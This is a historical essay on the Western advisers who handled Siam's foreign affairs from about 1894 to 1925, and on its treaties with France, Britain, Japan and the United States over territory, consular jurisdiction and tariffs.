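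Rolin-Jaequemyns wanted to settle the quarrel with France in the same way. He proposed that three well-known jurists, his friend Asser, the Russian Fyodor Martens and the American John Bassett Moore, should interpret the Franco-Siamese treaty of 1867. Singh's account suggests he did so in about 1898. The treaty was a good choice for Siam. According to a pleading in a later case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), Siam had accepted France's protectorate over Cambodia under the treaty but had kept the provinces of Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon. France now wanted the first two.

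The king was ready to appoint the three men, but France did not agree to arbitrate. Singh thinks France feared an award in Siam's favour and preferred to rely on its gunboats. This is likely, as France had little to gain by asking judges to confirm a treaty that stood in its way. France could also reasonably have objected that two of the three arbitrators were old colleagues of Rolin-Jaequemyns, since Asser had founded the law review with him and Martens belonged to the Institute. The United States had agreed to arbitrate over money it had a good chance of winning, but France already had troops in Chantabun, and Siam could offer it no comparable reason to accept.

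### The Belgian lawyers

Legal reform depended less on other governments' consent. De Saint-Hubert explains that Rolin-Jaequemyns gave reform priority because bad courts gave foreign governments an excuse to interfere. He recruited young lawyers, mostly from Belgium. The first, Robert Kirkpatrick, arrived in 1894. By 1900 the ministry had a legal adviser and eleven assistants. Ten of the twelve were Belgian, and the other two were the Dutchman Patijn and the Japanese jurist Tokichi Masao.

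They began with cases the courts had left untried, and cleared about 4,000 in Bangkok alone. The government then extended the procedure to the provinces, where the lawyers could also investigate negligent judges. Next it placed a foreign assistant in each of the main reorganised courts. These assistants helped the Siamese judges apply the new laws but did not give judgment themselves. Siam therefore gained some foreign expertise without giving up control of its courts, unlike in the Phra Yot case, where France had insisted on its own judges.

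The same lawyers sat on a committee that drafted codes. Rolin-Jaequemyns thought it would be folly to impose purely Western law on a country as civilised as Siam, so the committee tried to combine older Siamese rules with modern principles. A code of civil procedure came out in 1896 and a temporary code of criminal procedure in 1897. The committee gave priority to a penal code because disputes over foreign protégés usually arose from criminal cases.

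The lawyers also supplied arguments against consular jurisdiction. In 1900 Auguste Dauge, one of the Belgians, wrote that its purpose was to give foreigners the legal protection that a less civilised country could not provide. He argued that this reason did not apply to people who were as well protected in Siam as at home. His argument would have covered many of the Asian protégés who caused Siam the most trouble, though by the same reasoning Europeans might still need their consuls.

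Rolin-Jaequemyns relied on people close to him. In 1895 Kirkpatrick acted as General Adviser while Rolin-Jaequemyns was in Europe, and the following year he married Rolin-Jaequemyns's eldest daughter. The government also promoted Kirkpatrick, which De Saint-Hubert presents as a reward for good work, and the Siamese princes who witnessed the wedding evidently did not mind. But it meant that the king's main source of legal advice was now largely one family and its compatriots. After relations with France improved, the French government asked for posts for its own lawyers, and Frenchmen gradually replaced most of the Belgians.

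### The treaty with Japan

The codes soon became useful in diplomacy. In 1898 Siam signed a treaty with Japan, and Rolin-Jaequemyns travelled to Japan to settle the last difficulties. The treaty gave Japan consular jurisdiction over its subjects in Siam a year before foreign consular courts closed in Japan. Japan already held similar rights in China.

Japan did, however, agree that its privilege would lapse once Siam had reformed its laws and courts to the required standard. No treaty power had formally agreed to this before. Japan lost little by this concession, because few Japanese lived in Siam, and it did not bind Britain or France. But it gave Siam a precedent and a reason to finish the codes. Japan's own 1894 treaty with Britain had contained a similar condition.

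According to Walraet, Rolin-Jaequemyns also used his 1898 stay in Japan to try to interest its government in a treaty with the Congo Free State, the African territory that King Leopold II of Belgium ruled personally. He had been vice-president of the Congo's highest court before he left Belgium. Walraet, writing for a colonial institute, admired this effort. A Siamese official might have been less pleased that the adviser was asking Japan for a favour for another ruler while Siam was negotiating with it. There is no sign that this harmed Siam, but it is the clearest case of Rolin-Jaequemyns serving someone else while in Siamese employment.

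### What the Siamese and the French thought of him

The Siamese honoured Rolin-Jaequemyns more than any other Western adviser. In 1896 Chulalongkorn made him Chao Phya Aphai Raja, a noble title that only one other Westerner had reached, the seventeenth-century Greek minister Constantine Phaulkon. When the king went to Europe in 1897, he appointed him to the five-member council that governed in his absence. In 1901, when Rolin-Jaequemyns was too ill to stay, the king visited him at home and lent him the royal yacht for the journey to Singapore. A bust of him has stood at Bangkok's law school since 1928, when King Prajadipok honoured him as Siam's "most devoted and loyal friend".

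French diplomats complained that Rolin-Jaequemyns controlled Devawongse. In a diary entry of August 1894, which Singh quotes, he wrote that the French discreetly congratulated the prince on freeing himself from "my tutorship" whenever Devawongse went against his advice.

Rolin-Jaequemyns complained that he prepared careful arguments in written messages, but Devawongse then met the French without him and gave up some of the points. In his view, the prince was intelligent but was not always firm and did not always understand exactly what words meant. The French took advantage, and even exaggerated what Devawongse had admitted.

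The complaint was probably accurate about some meetings, but it left out the risks Devawongse was taking. Rolin-Jaequemyns could draft a strong note, but Siam had to live with France's reaction to it. One of Damrong's daughters later said that Siamese people of the time knew a protest would only give the French an excuse to seize more land. Devawongse may have been polite on purpose. In the 1897 talks with Britain, he was the one who found the flaw in Article III and raised it in writing, but he failed because the king's ship was about to sail.

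Rolin-Jaequemyns died in Brussels in January 1902, while still helping Siam's diplomats in Europe. Oblas (1972), in *Treaty Revision and the Role of the American Foreign Affairs Adviser 1909-1925*, records that the Siamese minister in Paris received instructions that spring to find a replacement. The minister understood that Devawongse needed a trustworthy adviser for dealing with the foreign powers.

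## Edward Strobel and Jens Westengard in Siam: land exchanged for jurisdiction, 1903–1915

Siam's next General Adviser was Edward Strobel, who taught international law at Harvard Law School. His friend Jens Westengard, also on the law faculty, went to Bangkok as his assistant. Strobel ran most of Siam's foreign affairs until he died in January 1908, and Westengard succeeded him and stayed until 1915. They worked mainly on three treaties, with France in 1904 and 1907 and with Britain in 1909. Through these treaties, Siam gave up land and recovered an occupied port and part of its authority over foreigners.

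### Why an American

King Chulalongkorn had decided that Rolin-Jaequemyns came from too weak a country. He said that Belgium depended on Britain and France, so it could do nothing about the injustices Rolin-Jaequemyns saw in Siam, whereas the American government and public would have cared about an American adviser's difficulties. Prince Devawongse, the foreign minister, gave a simpler reason for preferring an American, which Numnonda quotes: "there is no danger from America of annexation".

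Strobel had practised diplomacy as well as taught it. According to *Edward Henry Strobel* (1908), an obituary in the American Journal of International Law, he had served at the American legation in Madrid, in the State Department and as minister to Chile. In 1899 Chile hired him as its counsel before a commission on claims between Chile and the United States, so he had already represented a foreign government against his own. John Hay, the American secretary of state, recommended him to the Siamese. They asked Hay to find out about his manners, and asked the same of their minister in Paris and the crown prince, who was studying in England.

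### Settling matters beforehand

Strobel described his work in a long letter to Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard. He went to the Foreign Office every afternoon to see that letters got prompt answers. He stayed on friendly terms with the foreign diplomats in Bangkok and settled disputes with them unofficially wherever he could.

Strobel treated legislation the same way, discussing the clauses of a bill with the legations before the government passed it. Foreigners answered to their consuls, so a Siamese law on harbours or companies would have little effect on foreign shipowners and merchants unless their legations accepted it. He expected the government to pass laws on companies, harbours, hackney carriages and secret societies this way by the end of the year.

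Ralph Paget, the British minister in Bangkok, was delighted, writing in a May 1907 report that "supineness, prevarication and tortuous dealings" had given way to promptness and rational discussion, and that Strobel now conducted all of Siam's foreign affairs. Devawongse had sometimes met the French without Rolin-Jaequemyns, the earlier adviser, but Strobel met them himself.

This praise came from a British diplomat, though, who had every reason to dislike delay, which had been one of Siam's few defences. Strobel's method also let foreign legations amend a bill while it was still a draft, and it depended heavily on his memory of what he had told each of them.

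### France, 1904

When Strobel stopped in Paris in November 1903, on his way to Bangkok, Siam's talks with France were close to collapse. French troops had occupied Chantabun for ten years. In a convention of October 1902, Siam agreed to cede about 20,000 square kilometres, including Bassac on the Mekong, in return for their departure (Srikrajib 2017, *Vers la suppression de l'exterritorialité au Siam*). French colonial politicians thought this was too little land, and France did not ratify the convention.

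France then also asked Siam to give up its suzerainty on the western bank of the Mekong and to accept consular agents with full powers of jurisdiction at Siem Reap and Sisophon. It wanted to try Cambodians living in Siam, whom the treaty of 1867 had left to the Siamese courts. The Siamese minister in Paris refused nearly everything, and the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, threatened to break off the talks.

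Strobel advised Siam to accept most of what France wanted. He saw no objection to French jurisdiction over Cambodians, and he thought the plots of land France wanted along the western bank were harmless as long as the treaty limited them to commercial use. After he took up his post in January 1904, he told the King and his ministers that if they refused now, France would return with harsher demands. By some accounts he also threatened to resign if they rejected his advice.

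If he did threaten to leave, the threat must have carried weight, because Siam had waited more than two years for a new General Adviser and had only just got one. He would also have gone well beyond an adviser's role by pressuring the government to agree with him instead of only giving his opinion.

Siam signed an agreement with France on 13 February 1904. France promised to leave Chantabun and accepted limits on registering protégés much like those Britain had accepted in 1899. Siam gave up the land it had agreed to cede in the 1902 convention, the part of Luang Prabang west of the Mekong, and the port of Krat with its neighbouring islands. France also gained the right to be consulted about public works in the Siamese part of the Mekong valley.

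Siam therefore gave up more than the 1902 terms required for the same evacuation, and it regained one port but lost another along the coast. This was not mainly Strobel's fault, since France had rejected the 1902 terms before he arrived. His warning is harder to assess because nobody could test what France would have done if Siam had refused, but France sought more land within three years even though Siam had agreed.

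### France, 1907

French officials hinted at another exchange when Strobel passed through Paris in February 1907, and he found their proposal waiting in Bangkok. France wanted Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon, the Cambodian provinces that Siam had kept under the treaty of 1867. In return it offered Krat, which it had held for only three years, some islands, and Donsai, a wedge of land that cut into Siam's north-eastern frontier.

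Strobel thought the exchange much too favourable to France. He advised the Siamese to ask also for jurisdiction over French Asian subjects in Siam, who caused most of the trouble over protégés. In the 1890s French consuls had registered people who paid a small fee and said their ancestors came from the eastern bank of the Mekong. France accepted the additional request, and the two governments signed on 23 March 1907, after about a month of talks.

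Numnonda's article on the American advisers credits this quick success to Strobel's "capable handling" and calls it a master stroke. Numnonda's earlier thesis, finished in 1966, more cautiously suggests that France was either tired of protecting people who hardly differed from the Siamese or willing to give up legal privileges in exchange for the provinces. The last explanation seems the best, since France had already asked for Battambang and Angkor in 1897 and opened the talks of 1907. Strobel's contribution was to see that France wanted the land enough to give up something other than land for it.

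He told the Siamese that losing the provinces would not hurt them as long as they gained jurisdiction over a foreign power's subjects, which would satisfy their pride. Hamilton King, the American minister in Bangkok, called the provinces "French" in sentiment and language. He presumably meant Cambodian, since few people there can have spoken French.

### How the new courts worked

France handed over jurisdiction over its Asian subjects in stages. Suppose a Siamese trader in Korat sued a Lao farmer who had registered with the French consulate in 1905. The provincial court would hear the case as an international court, a Siamese court following special rules that Siam had agreed with a treaty power. Britain had accepted such a court in the north under an 1883 treaty, and the French treaty extended the system to the whole country.

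Hamilton King sent the rules to Washington in *Minister King to the Secretary of State*. The court had to tell the French consul the date of the hearing and show him its decision before making it final. At any time before judgment, the consul could demand the case in writing and try it himself. If the farmer appealed, two European judges had to sign the judgment of the appeal court in Bangkok.

A farmer who registered after 23 March 1907 would go before the ordinary Siamese courts, and the consul could not take his case. French citizens from Europe still came under their consul's jurisdiction, except in the north, where the treaty of 1904 had placed them under the international courts.

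The consul lost the power to take over cases in each area of law once Siam's code for that area came into force, so Siam had good reason to finish its codes quickly. The penal code came first. Tokichi Masao, the Japanese jurist, had worked on a draft with Rolin-Jaequemyns's Belgian lawyers. Georges Padoux, a Frenchman who became legislative adviser in 1905, led the later drafting, and Strobel sat on the commission that revised the code. It took effect in 1908, and under the treaty rules French consuls could then no longer take over the criminal cases it covered. They could still take over civil cases until Siam had a civil code, which was years away.

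### The offer to Britain

Chulalongkorn left for Europe on 27 March 1907, four days after the French treaty, and did not return until November. In April Strobel told Paget that the time had come for Britain to acquire territory in the Malay Peninsula. He suggested that Siam could cede Kelantan, Trengganu and Kedah, three Malay states under Siamese suzerainty, in return for concessions on jurisdiction. According to Numnonda, the idea was Strobel's own.

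Strobel had not yet obtained the King's consent. When the British asked whether the Siamese government was ready to talk, he sounded out Prince Damrong, the interior minister, who was discouraging. Strobel proposed to wait for the King, whom he expected to win over through personal influence, as he had with the French treaty. After the King came home, Strobel did not bring the matter up for six days. Chulalongkorn said of Kelantan and Trengganu, "I feel no interest in those States", and told Strobel to do what he liked with them, but he would not commit himself on Kedah.

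For about seven months the British knew what Siam's chief adviser was willing to give up, though as far as the record shows, the King had not agreed to any of it. If Chulalongkorn had refused, Britain would still have learned that his adviser did not think the states worth keeping. The gamble worked because Strobel had judged the King fairly well. After visiting the peninsula in 1891, Chulalongkorn had written that if Britain took these states, Siam would lose prestige but nothing material except the *bunga mas*, the ornamental gold flowers that the sultans sent as tribute.

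King Chulalongkorn also negotiated in person. On his 1907 journey to Europe, he wanted the treaty powers to give up part of their jurisdiction and let Siam raise its import duty from 3 to 10 per cent. Manalapanacharoen (2019), in *Die zweite Europareise Königs Chulalongkorn, der wiederholte Eklat der Ordensverleihung*, uses an 18-page letter that the King wrote to the crown prince from Windsor Castle on 23 June, just after a tense conversation with Sir Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the British Foreign Office. Hardinge complained about Siamese standards and insisted that Germans should have no part in a planned railway to the south. Neither man promised anything, but Manalapanacharoen thinks the conversation gave the treaty of 1909 an important push.

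### Why Strobel wanted to be rid of the Malay states

Strobel said of the states that, if not for appearances, he would "rather give them away for nothing" than have Siam hold them with all their difficulties. He told the King that a doctor sometimes had to cut off a diseased limb to save the body.

Strobel had good evidence that Siam's control was weak. In 1903 Sir Frank Swettenham, the British governor in Singapore, had gone to Kelantan and tried to persuade its sultan to leave Siam for Britain. A British company there quarrelled constantly with the adviser Siam had appointed. The Sultan of Trengganu quietly ignored Siamese orders, and Westengard came back from Kedah in 1906 reporting that it was "running wild". The secret convention of 1897 made things worse, because it let Britain veto foreign concessions in these states. Strobel thought Britain would end up with the states anyway and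 give nothing in return.

Many Siamese officials disagreed. By 1905 French, Danish and Italian subjects in the north already came before international courts, and these officials thought the rest of consular jurisdiction would fade in the same way. They argued that the longer Siam waited, the less it would have to give up. Strobel answered that Siam was ceding the land to end the 1897 convention, and that jurisdiction was a separate matter. The convention was secret, so he could not use this argument, his best, in public.

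He also kept the details of the talks to the King and a very small circle. This reduced leaks and interference, but it angered princes and officials who learned of the terms late. When the treaty was ratified in July 1909, Prince Rabi, the justice minister, complained that the Foreign Ministry had never officially told him its terms on jurisdiction, though his ministry had to run the courts it created. Rabi then applied the terms so rigidly that the British protested.

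### Haggling over the terms

Paget saw at once how good the offer was and wrote to London that "the advantage of the bargain would appear to be entirely on our side." Sir John Anderson, who had succeeded Swettenham in Singapore, wanted more land. Paget asked for Perlis, Setul and Pattani, arguing that their people were Malays too. Strobel replied that they had better stop if this was how Paget meant to negotiate, and he refused to give up Pattani or Setul. Then, to Paget's surprise, he calmly conceded Perlis. Numnonda guesses that he did so because it seemed to belong with Kedah.

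Strobel died in mid-January 1908, about a month after the formal talks started. Paget now asked for the Langkawi islands and the southern part of Rahman. Westengard was willing to give them up if Britain's Malay administration cut the interest rate on a proposed railway loan from 4 to 3¾ per cent. On a loan of £4 million, this would have saved Siam at most £10,000 a year. Paget refused to link the loan to the land, and Siam ceded the land and paid 4 per cent.

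Paget and Devawongse signed the treaty on 10 March 1909. Siam transferred its rights over Kelantan, Trengganu, Kedah and Perlis. Numnonda's *Negotiations Regarding the Cession of Siamese Malay States 1907-1909* gives their population as about 558,000 and their area as nearly 15,000 square miles. Britain cancelled the 1897 convention, and Siam promised instead not to cede or lease territory in its part of the peninsula to a foreign government, or to let foreigners set up coaling stations or naval docks there. This restricted Siam less, since it could now grant an ordinary mining lease without asking Britain.

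The Federated Malay States, a group of states under British protection, lent Siam up to £4 million to build a railway south towards Singapore. They also repaid about £387,000 that the ceded states owed to Bangkok. If Siam was six months late with a railway payment, the lender could take over the finished sections and run them until Siam had paid. Siam also promised that the chief engineer would be British.

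Strobel originally asked Britain to declare its support for higher import duties as well. The treaty does not mention duties and leaves the older agreements otherwise in force, so the 3 per cent limit remained.

### Paget's choice of negotiator

Strobel's death had given the treaty's opponents their chance. The King flatly rejected the draft of February 1908, and officials who had known little about the talks began to send in amendments. Paget tried to control this by insisting that the government deal with him only through Westengard. Otherwise, he said, he would abandon the talks and go home, since he had no other business in Siam.

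Numnonda's article places this ultimatum near the end of the negotiations, but it cites a dispatch from Hamilton King dated 29 January 1908, two weeks after Strobel died. Paget therefore probably made the demand while the Siamese were deciding who should replace Strobel, which would make it a more serious intrusion. Numnonda's thesis describes a different threat in early 1909, when Paget announced that he would leave on 10 March whether or not Siam had signed. Westengard used this deadline to get the King of Siam's consent on 9 March. Paget may have made both threats.

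A negotiator can have good reasons to prefer dealing with a particular person on the other side. Westengard knew what Strobel had already agreed and, unlike most of the princes, understood the whole package. An agreement is also worth more if the person who makes it can get his own government to keep it. But a negotiator may also prefer the person who concedes most, and the government in Bangkok would not have been able to tell the two motives apart.

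Westengard's dealings with Paget support both readings. He struck out a clause on territory near British India because someone might read it as covering Bangkok, and he refused to promise in writing that Siam would hire British judges. But he also offered Langkawi and Rahman for a quarter of one per cent. When Anderson wanted a firmer commitment to build the railway, Westengard quickly drafted one, but the King refused to have it in the agreement. Siam instead gave a looser assurance in a letter that also ruled out any foreign control of the line.

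Strobel was willing to put all British subjects under the international courts and thought the point settled. King Chulalongkorn objected that France had already agreed to send newly registered subjects to the ordinary Siamese courts, and that Siam could not accept less from Britain. Paget gave way, but asked for safeguards in the ordinary courts in return.

Paget probably preferred Westengard mostly because he wanted the treaty finished, and by 1909 the flow of amendments could have sunk it. But some of the better terms for Siam came from the people Paget wanted to keep out of the negotiations. A government in this position learns little from the other side's praise for its negotiator. It learns more by comparing what its negotiator gives up with what others obtain when they step in.

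### What Britain kept

Numnonda sums up the treaty of 1909 as Britain relinquishing its extraterritorial rights over all its subjects, European and Asian. The protocol attached to the treaty gave up much less. It set out these rules for a British subject whom someone sued or prosecuted:

| Defendant | Court | European in the court | Could the consul take the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, registered before the treaty | International | A legal adviser | Yes, until a code covered the matter |
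| European, registered before the treaty | International | A judge, whose opinion prevailed | Yes, until a code covered the matter |
| Asian, registered later | Ordinary Siamese | A legal adviser | No |
| European, registered later | Ordinary Siamese | A judge, whose opinion prevailed | No |

A British defendant in the provinces could also ask to have the trial moved to Bangkok, and appeal judgments needed two European signatures. In a confidential letter, Westengard promised the same for the Dika Court, Siam's highest, which he joined as a judge in 1911. The international courts would close only when Siam had finished all its codes, and Britain could keep the European advisers in the ordinary courts for longer.

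This comes close to the plan that Boissonade had attacked in Japan in 1887. If a Siamese merchant sued a Scottish one in 1910, the European judge's opinion would decide the case, even if his Siamese colleagues disagreed. But the judge worked for the Siamese government and applied Siamese law where Siam had a code, unlike the consul who would have decided the case in 1908. Britain also gave up more than France had, because the French treaty left Europeans outside the north under their consuls' jurisdiction.

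Devawongse obtained one more concession in an exchange of letters on the day the treaty was signed. Paget promised that Britain would consider removing the European advisers when Siam no longer needed them, and that it would judge the question on its merits, without asking for anything in return. Siam had given up land for each previous step, so it had reason to want that promise in writing.

In exchange for jurisdiction, Siam let British subjects own property anywhere in the country, a right it had long withheld as a bargaining card. To limit the damage, officials excluded a strip five miles wide on each side of the new southern railway from one British company's prospecting licence. When the company asked for a better licence, the government closed the whole strip to British enterprise. Most of these disputes were not settled until 1911.

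Westengard negotiated a similar treaty with Denmark in 1913. He went back to Harvard in 1915 without having persuaded his own government to give up its consular court.

### Was it a good price?

Strobel valued the Malay states at almost nothing and thought Siam was better off without them, so he was unlikely to hold out for a high price. Paget, however, told the foreign secretary that they were "incomparably more valuable" than the provinces France had just obtained, and British officials in Singapore had wanted the northern states since at least 1904. Siam might therefore have got more for them, but Strobel opened by offering three of the northern states, and the amount of land only increased after that.

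The officials who wanted to wait, however, had a weaker case than it seems. Waiting might have ended consular jurisdiction with fewer concessions, but it would not have removed the 1897 convention, and British influence in Kelantan was growing. Siam lost no more land to Britain or France in the thirty years after the 1909 exchange. The rivalry between the two powers and their greater worries in Europe probably protected Siam more than any treaty did, but Strobel had left them fewer things to quarrel with Siam about. On balance, the exchange was probably sensible, but Siam should probably have got more in return.

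The King disliked defending the exchange and told Paget that the public would see a needless sacrifice, because people did not know about the secret convention. His ministers wanted to publish the convention once it was cancelled, but he refused, fearing complaints from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In 1910 the British government of India printed it by mistake.

### Who the client was

Strobel's contract was with the Siamese government, and in practice he served the King. He was loyal to the King in the sense that he sincerely thought the exchanges would make Siam safer. When he resigned his Harvard chair in 1906 to return to Bangkok, he said of the Siamese, "I love the people". But he decided for himself what was good for them and then worked to persuade the King. Most of the King's ministers and officials had little chance to instruct Strobel.

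The sultans had no representative in the negotiations. Neither Britain nor Siam consulted them, and they learned about the cession from rumours and the Singapore newspapers. In 1908 the Sultan of Kedah asked the Foreign Office in London to hear him before it settled anything, but he next heard that Britain had signed. He complained that Siam had sold his country and people "as one sells a bullock". He could forgive Britain for buying them, since it owed him nothing, but he could not forgive Siam for selling them.

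The Sultan of Kelantan sent his chief minister to Bangkok with a petition against the transfer. W. A. Graham, the British adviser Siam had appointed in Kelantan, wrote privately to Prince Damrong about the sultan's distress and got no reply. Graham behaved as though his client were the sultan rather than Siam. He also stood to lose his post, since Britain would install its own adviser.

The Sultan of Trengganu called the Siamese thieves who were giving away what did not belong to them, and he sent his tribute early to remind Bangkok that it held only a suzerain's rights. The British Colonial Office partly agreed with this legal argument. It advised against annexing the states because Siam had ceded "something less than sovereignty" and because removing the sultans might lead to fighting.

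Strobel could hardly have represented both the King and the sultans, because their interests conflicted. He owed the sultans nothing under his contract, and Siam had the duty to protect them. He advised Siam to give up that duty on terms that left it better off, and serving the King better on this point meant doing more harm to the sultans.

Britain had to negotiate with each ruler afterwards. Kelantan accepted a British adviser in 1910, but Trengganu admitted only an agent with consular functions and did not accept an adviser until 1919. Kedah did not sign until 1923. Its sultan obtained a promise that Britain would never transfer its rights over the state to another power without his written consent.

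## Eldon James, Francis Sayre and the end of consular jurisdiction in Siam, 1915–1937

When Jens Westengard went home in 1915, Britain, France and Denmark had already put many of their people under Siamese courts. The United States had not, and the old treaties still held Siam's import duty at 3 per cent. Siam ended the fixed duty in 1927 and the last foreign legal privileges about ten years later. Francis Sayre, a Harvard law professor and President Woodrow Wilson's son-in-law, received most of the credit because he travelled around Europe in 1924–25 persuading governments to sign new treaties. Siam's own diplomats had done more to prepare his success than his admirers realised, and they did not always follow their American advisers' recommendations.

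### An offer refused

Westengard had first approached his own government in August 1909, five months after Britain signed its treaty. He and Hamilton King, the American minister in Bangkok, drafted a treaty on the British model. King warned that the missionaries might object. Only about 155 Americans lived in Siam, nearly all missionaries, and they had built churches, schools and hospitals on land they had no clear title to. At King's suggestion, Siam agreed to give them proper deeds. Westengard took this promise to the Presbyterian mission board in New York, and Oblas records that the board then told the State Department of its "cordial readiness" to put its missionaries under Siamese courts.

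The State Department was harder to persuade. According to Suthiwartnarueput, it largely adopted the views of John MacMurray, an official who had served in Bangkok. MacMurray pointed out that Britain had received land for its concessions and that the United States would get nothing comparable. The consul's right to take over a case would protect Americans less, since about half of them lived in the north and the only American consulate was in Bangkok. Officials also feared that China and Korea would ask for the same terms.

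The department offered instead to give up the American consular court within a year after Siam had finished its codes and had them working satisfactorily. The United States would also recognise Siam's tariff autonomy, on condition that Siam never charged higher duties on American goods than on other countries' goods.

Westengard urged Prince Devawongse, the foreign minister, to accept. He wrote in April 1912 that reform needed better-paid officials and better equipment, and that a 3 per cent duty could not pay for them. He opposed asking the powers for a slightly higher rate, because each would want something in return for its consent and Siam would pay "heavy prices for slight advantage".

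But the American offer would not have brought in any money by itself. Its condition ruled out taxing American goods more heavily than British ones, so Siam could not raise the duty on American cloth to 10 per cent while its British treaty held the duty on British cloth at 3. Siam had to wait until every other treaty power had agreed.

Devawongse refused because of the courts, as Oblas explains in *A Very Small Part of World Affairs*. Britain had already agreed to put its subjects under Siamese courts before the codes were complete. Devawongse reasoned that if Siam now let the Americans keep their consular court until the codes were finished, Britain and France would think it had changed its policy and would refuse further talks until then. He wanted an American treaty that copied the British one, which he could then use to ask for more. King Vajiravudh, who had succeeded Chulalongkorn in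 1910, agreed with him in October 1912.

Later events mostly support Devawongse. Denmark accepted the British model in March 1913. In 1919 Britain refused new talks on jurisdiction until other powers had signed treaties like its 1909 treaty, so it did compare their terms with its own. Siam did not finish its codes until 1935, and under the American offer it would probably have had an American consular court until about then.

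Westengard's best remaining argument was that an early American promise on duties would have set an example. But when the United States did set that example in 1920, Britain and France took more than four years to follow it. Devawongse had no other plan for raising the duty, a weakness that later advisers and diplomats had to keep reminding him of.

### The adviser who stayed in the background

Westengard tried again in Washington in 1913 and 1914, and kept trying after he left Siamese service. The State Department told him at one point that Siam would have to wait for a settlement with Turkey, which had just abolished consular jurisdiction without the powers' consent. Westengard asked William Jennings Bryan, the secretary of state, whether a law-abiding country should be refused because another had broken the law. By 1916 the department had drafted a treaty in which the United States gave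 up both consular jurisdiction and control of Siam's duties, but the United States entered the war in April 1917 before the two governments could conclude the treaty.

Siam's official adviser from 1915 to 1917 was Wolcott Pitkin, a young lawyer who had been attorney general in Puerto Rico. He had little influence. When the government downgraded the title of his office, he protested that foreigners in Bangkok would think it lacked confidence in him. The King remarked that Pitkin was inexperienced and had never held a prominent position. Pitkin later wrote a pamphlet that argued for new treaties and described Siam's help to the Allies in the war. In 1923, when the post was about to fall vacant again, Pitkin's successor suggested asking him to recommend someone, but Devawongse disliked the idea.

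### Eldon James and Prince Charoon

That successor was Eldon James, a former dean of the University of Missouri's law school. Numnonda reports in *The American Foreign Affairs Advisers in Thailand, 1917-1940* that the Siamese minister in Washington doubted whether James had enough government experience, but recommended him for his "unusually pleasant manner".

In late 1918 France offered Siam a treaty on jurisdiction similar to Britain's. James advised Devawongse to insist on tariff autonomy as well. He pointed out that only 225 Frenchmen would come under Siamese courts, and that in return France wanted its people to be able to live and own land anywhere in the country. If Siam granted those rights in exchange for jurisdiction alone, it would have little left to offer for control of its tariffs.

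James then negotiated in Bangkok with Gaston Kahn, the French minister. Meanwhile Prince Charoon, Siam's minister in Paris and an English-trained barrister, had the more ambitious aim of ending all foreign interference in the courts. He thought the peace conference was the time to ask, since Siam had fought on the Allied side. On 22 February 1919 he gave the British delegation a draft treaty, and he gave the French and Americans the same proposals.

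James did not yet know that Charoon had acted. He had just warned Devawongse that the plan would fail when Kahn came angrily into his office on 5 March and asked what Siam was doing. James wanted to keep Charoon's draft from Kahn for now, but Devawongse insisted on showing it to him. Kahn suspended the talks and left for Paris, where he offered worse terms, including two foreign judges on the Dika Court, Siam's highest. In 1923 Devawongse was still blaming Charoon for the loss of the French treaty.

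Charoon had misjudged the mood at the conference. He had also misread the British treaty of 1909 when he first objected to Kahn's draft, and James had corrected him. But his gamble, which delayed the French treaty by about six years, probably improved it. The treaty France eventually signed set a date for the end of its legal privileges and recognised tariff autonomy, and Kahn's Bangkok draft had done neither.

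In September 1919 Charoon brought Siam's diplomats in Europe and America together in Paris, with James and Prince Traidos, the second-ranking official at the foreign ministry. They agreed that Siam could accept safeguards for foreigners in its courts, preferably with a fixed end. Phya Buri Navarasth, the minister in London, suggested that if a power demanded reassurance on customs duties, Siam could promise a maximum rate for a limited number of years.

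### The American treaty of 1920

James and Phya Prabha Karawongse, the Siamese minister in Washington, took the same approach with the Americans. In December 1919 the State Department proposed to put Americans under the jurisdiction of Siamese courts, but to let a consul take a pending case out of any court, even the Dika Court. Diplomats called this power the right of evocation. The department promised only to consider ending it five years after Siam had finished the codes.

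James and Phya Prabha objected most strongly that the right had no end date. Siam would have to negotiate again to end it, and had given up land to win earlier concessions. Siam would rather have accepted a right that expired automatically after twenty years. The two men also argued that the Dika Court was legally the court of the King in person, so the right would have let a consul override the King.

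In February 1920 Frank Polk, the acting secretary of state, took the dispute to President Wilson, who had met the Siamese delegates in Paris. Wilson replied that "there is a great deal of force in their contentions". The department accepted a five-year limit and exempted the Dika Court, and the two governments signed on 16 December 1920.

Devawongse nearly refused this treaty too. It would let the American consul take cases from more courts, and for longer, than the 1909 treaty allowed the British consul, and Devawongse expected Britain to refuse further talks. He finally agreed after James, Charoon, Phya Prabha and Phya Buri all urged him to sign.

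The treaty recognised Siam's tariff autonomy on condition that every other treaty power agreed to higher duties without asking for anything in return. The Americans meant this to help Siam as well as themselves, because it gave Siam a reason to refuse any power that asked for a concession. But it also meant that one small country could delay the whole change. Japan signed a similar treaty in March 1924, which left ten European countries still to agree.

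### A resignation that became a mission

James returned to teaching in 1923. Sayre replaced him on a one-year appointment, and in May 1924 he told King Vajiravudh that he was leaving because of his children's health. At their farewell audience, the King remarked that Siam had repeatedly failed to get new treaties from the European diplomats in Bangkok. Sayre said that Siam should go directly to the governments in Europe. The King asked Sayre to do it, and he agreed.

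This is the version in Sayre's memoir, *Glad Adventure*, which Oblas follows. Numnonda and Suthiwartnarueput make the mission sound more deliberate. In their accounts, the government concluded that diplomats living in Bangkok would never give up their own privileges, and that only personal visits to the foreign ministries would work. That may well be true, but Sayre would hardly have been free to tour Europe for the King if he had not resigned.

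### France and the Rajburi assault

Sayre reached Paris early in December 1924. France had agreed in June 1923 to negotiate on the American model. Its minister in Bangkok, Fernand Pila, had told his government that Siam had nothing material to give and that France should seek goodwill instead. France still presented a list of wishes, including more French legal advisers and the teaching of French in Siamese schools. It said these were not compensation, which the American treaty ruled out, and Siam granted them.

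The two sides planned to sign on 31 January 1925. A few days before, while Sayre was in The Hague opening talks with the Dutch, news arrived that a Siamese man had assaulted a Frenchwoman at Rajburi, west of Bangkok. The French chargé d'affaires reported that the motive was hatred of foreigners, and the French Foreign Ministry postponed the signing. Pila, who was on leave in Paris and negotiating for France, assured Sayre that his government would not exploit the incident, but said France would need more safeguards if the attacker had acted out of hostility to foreigners.

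Sayre told Bangkok to have a foreign legal adviser present at the preliminary investigation of the attack, so that the French public would trust the result. The King sent a personal promise of full justice. The investigation found that the attacker had been drunk, but the government had forgotten to send a foreign adviser, and the French wanted to wait for the trial. Sayre persuaded them to sign the treaty on 14 February with a note attached, which allowed France to reopen negotiations on safeguards in the courts if the trial brought out something serious.

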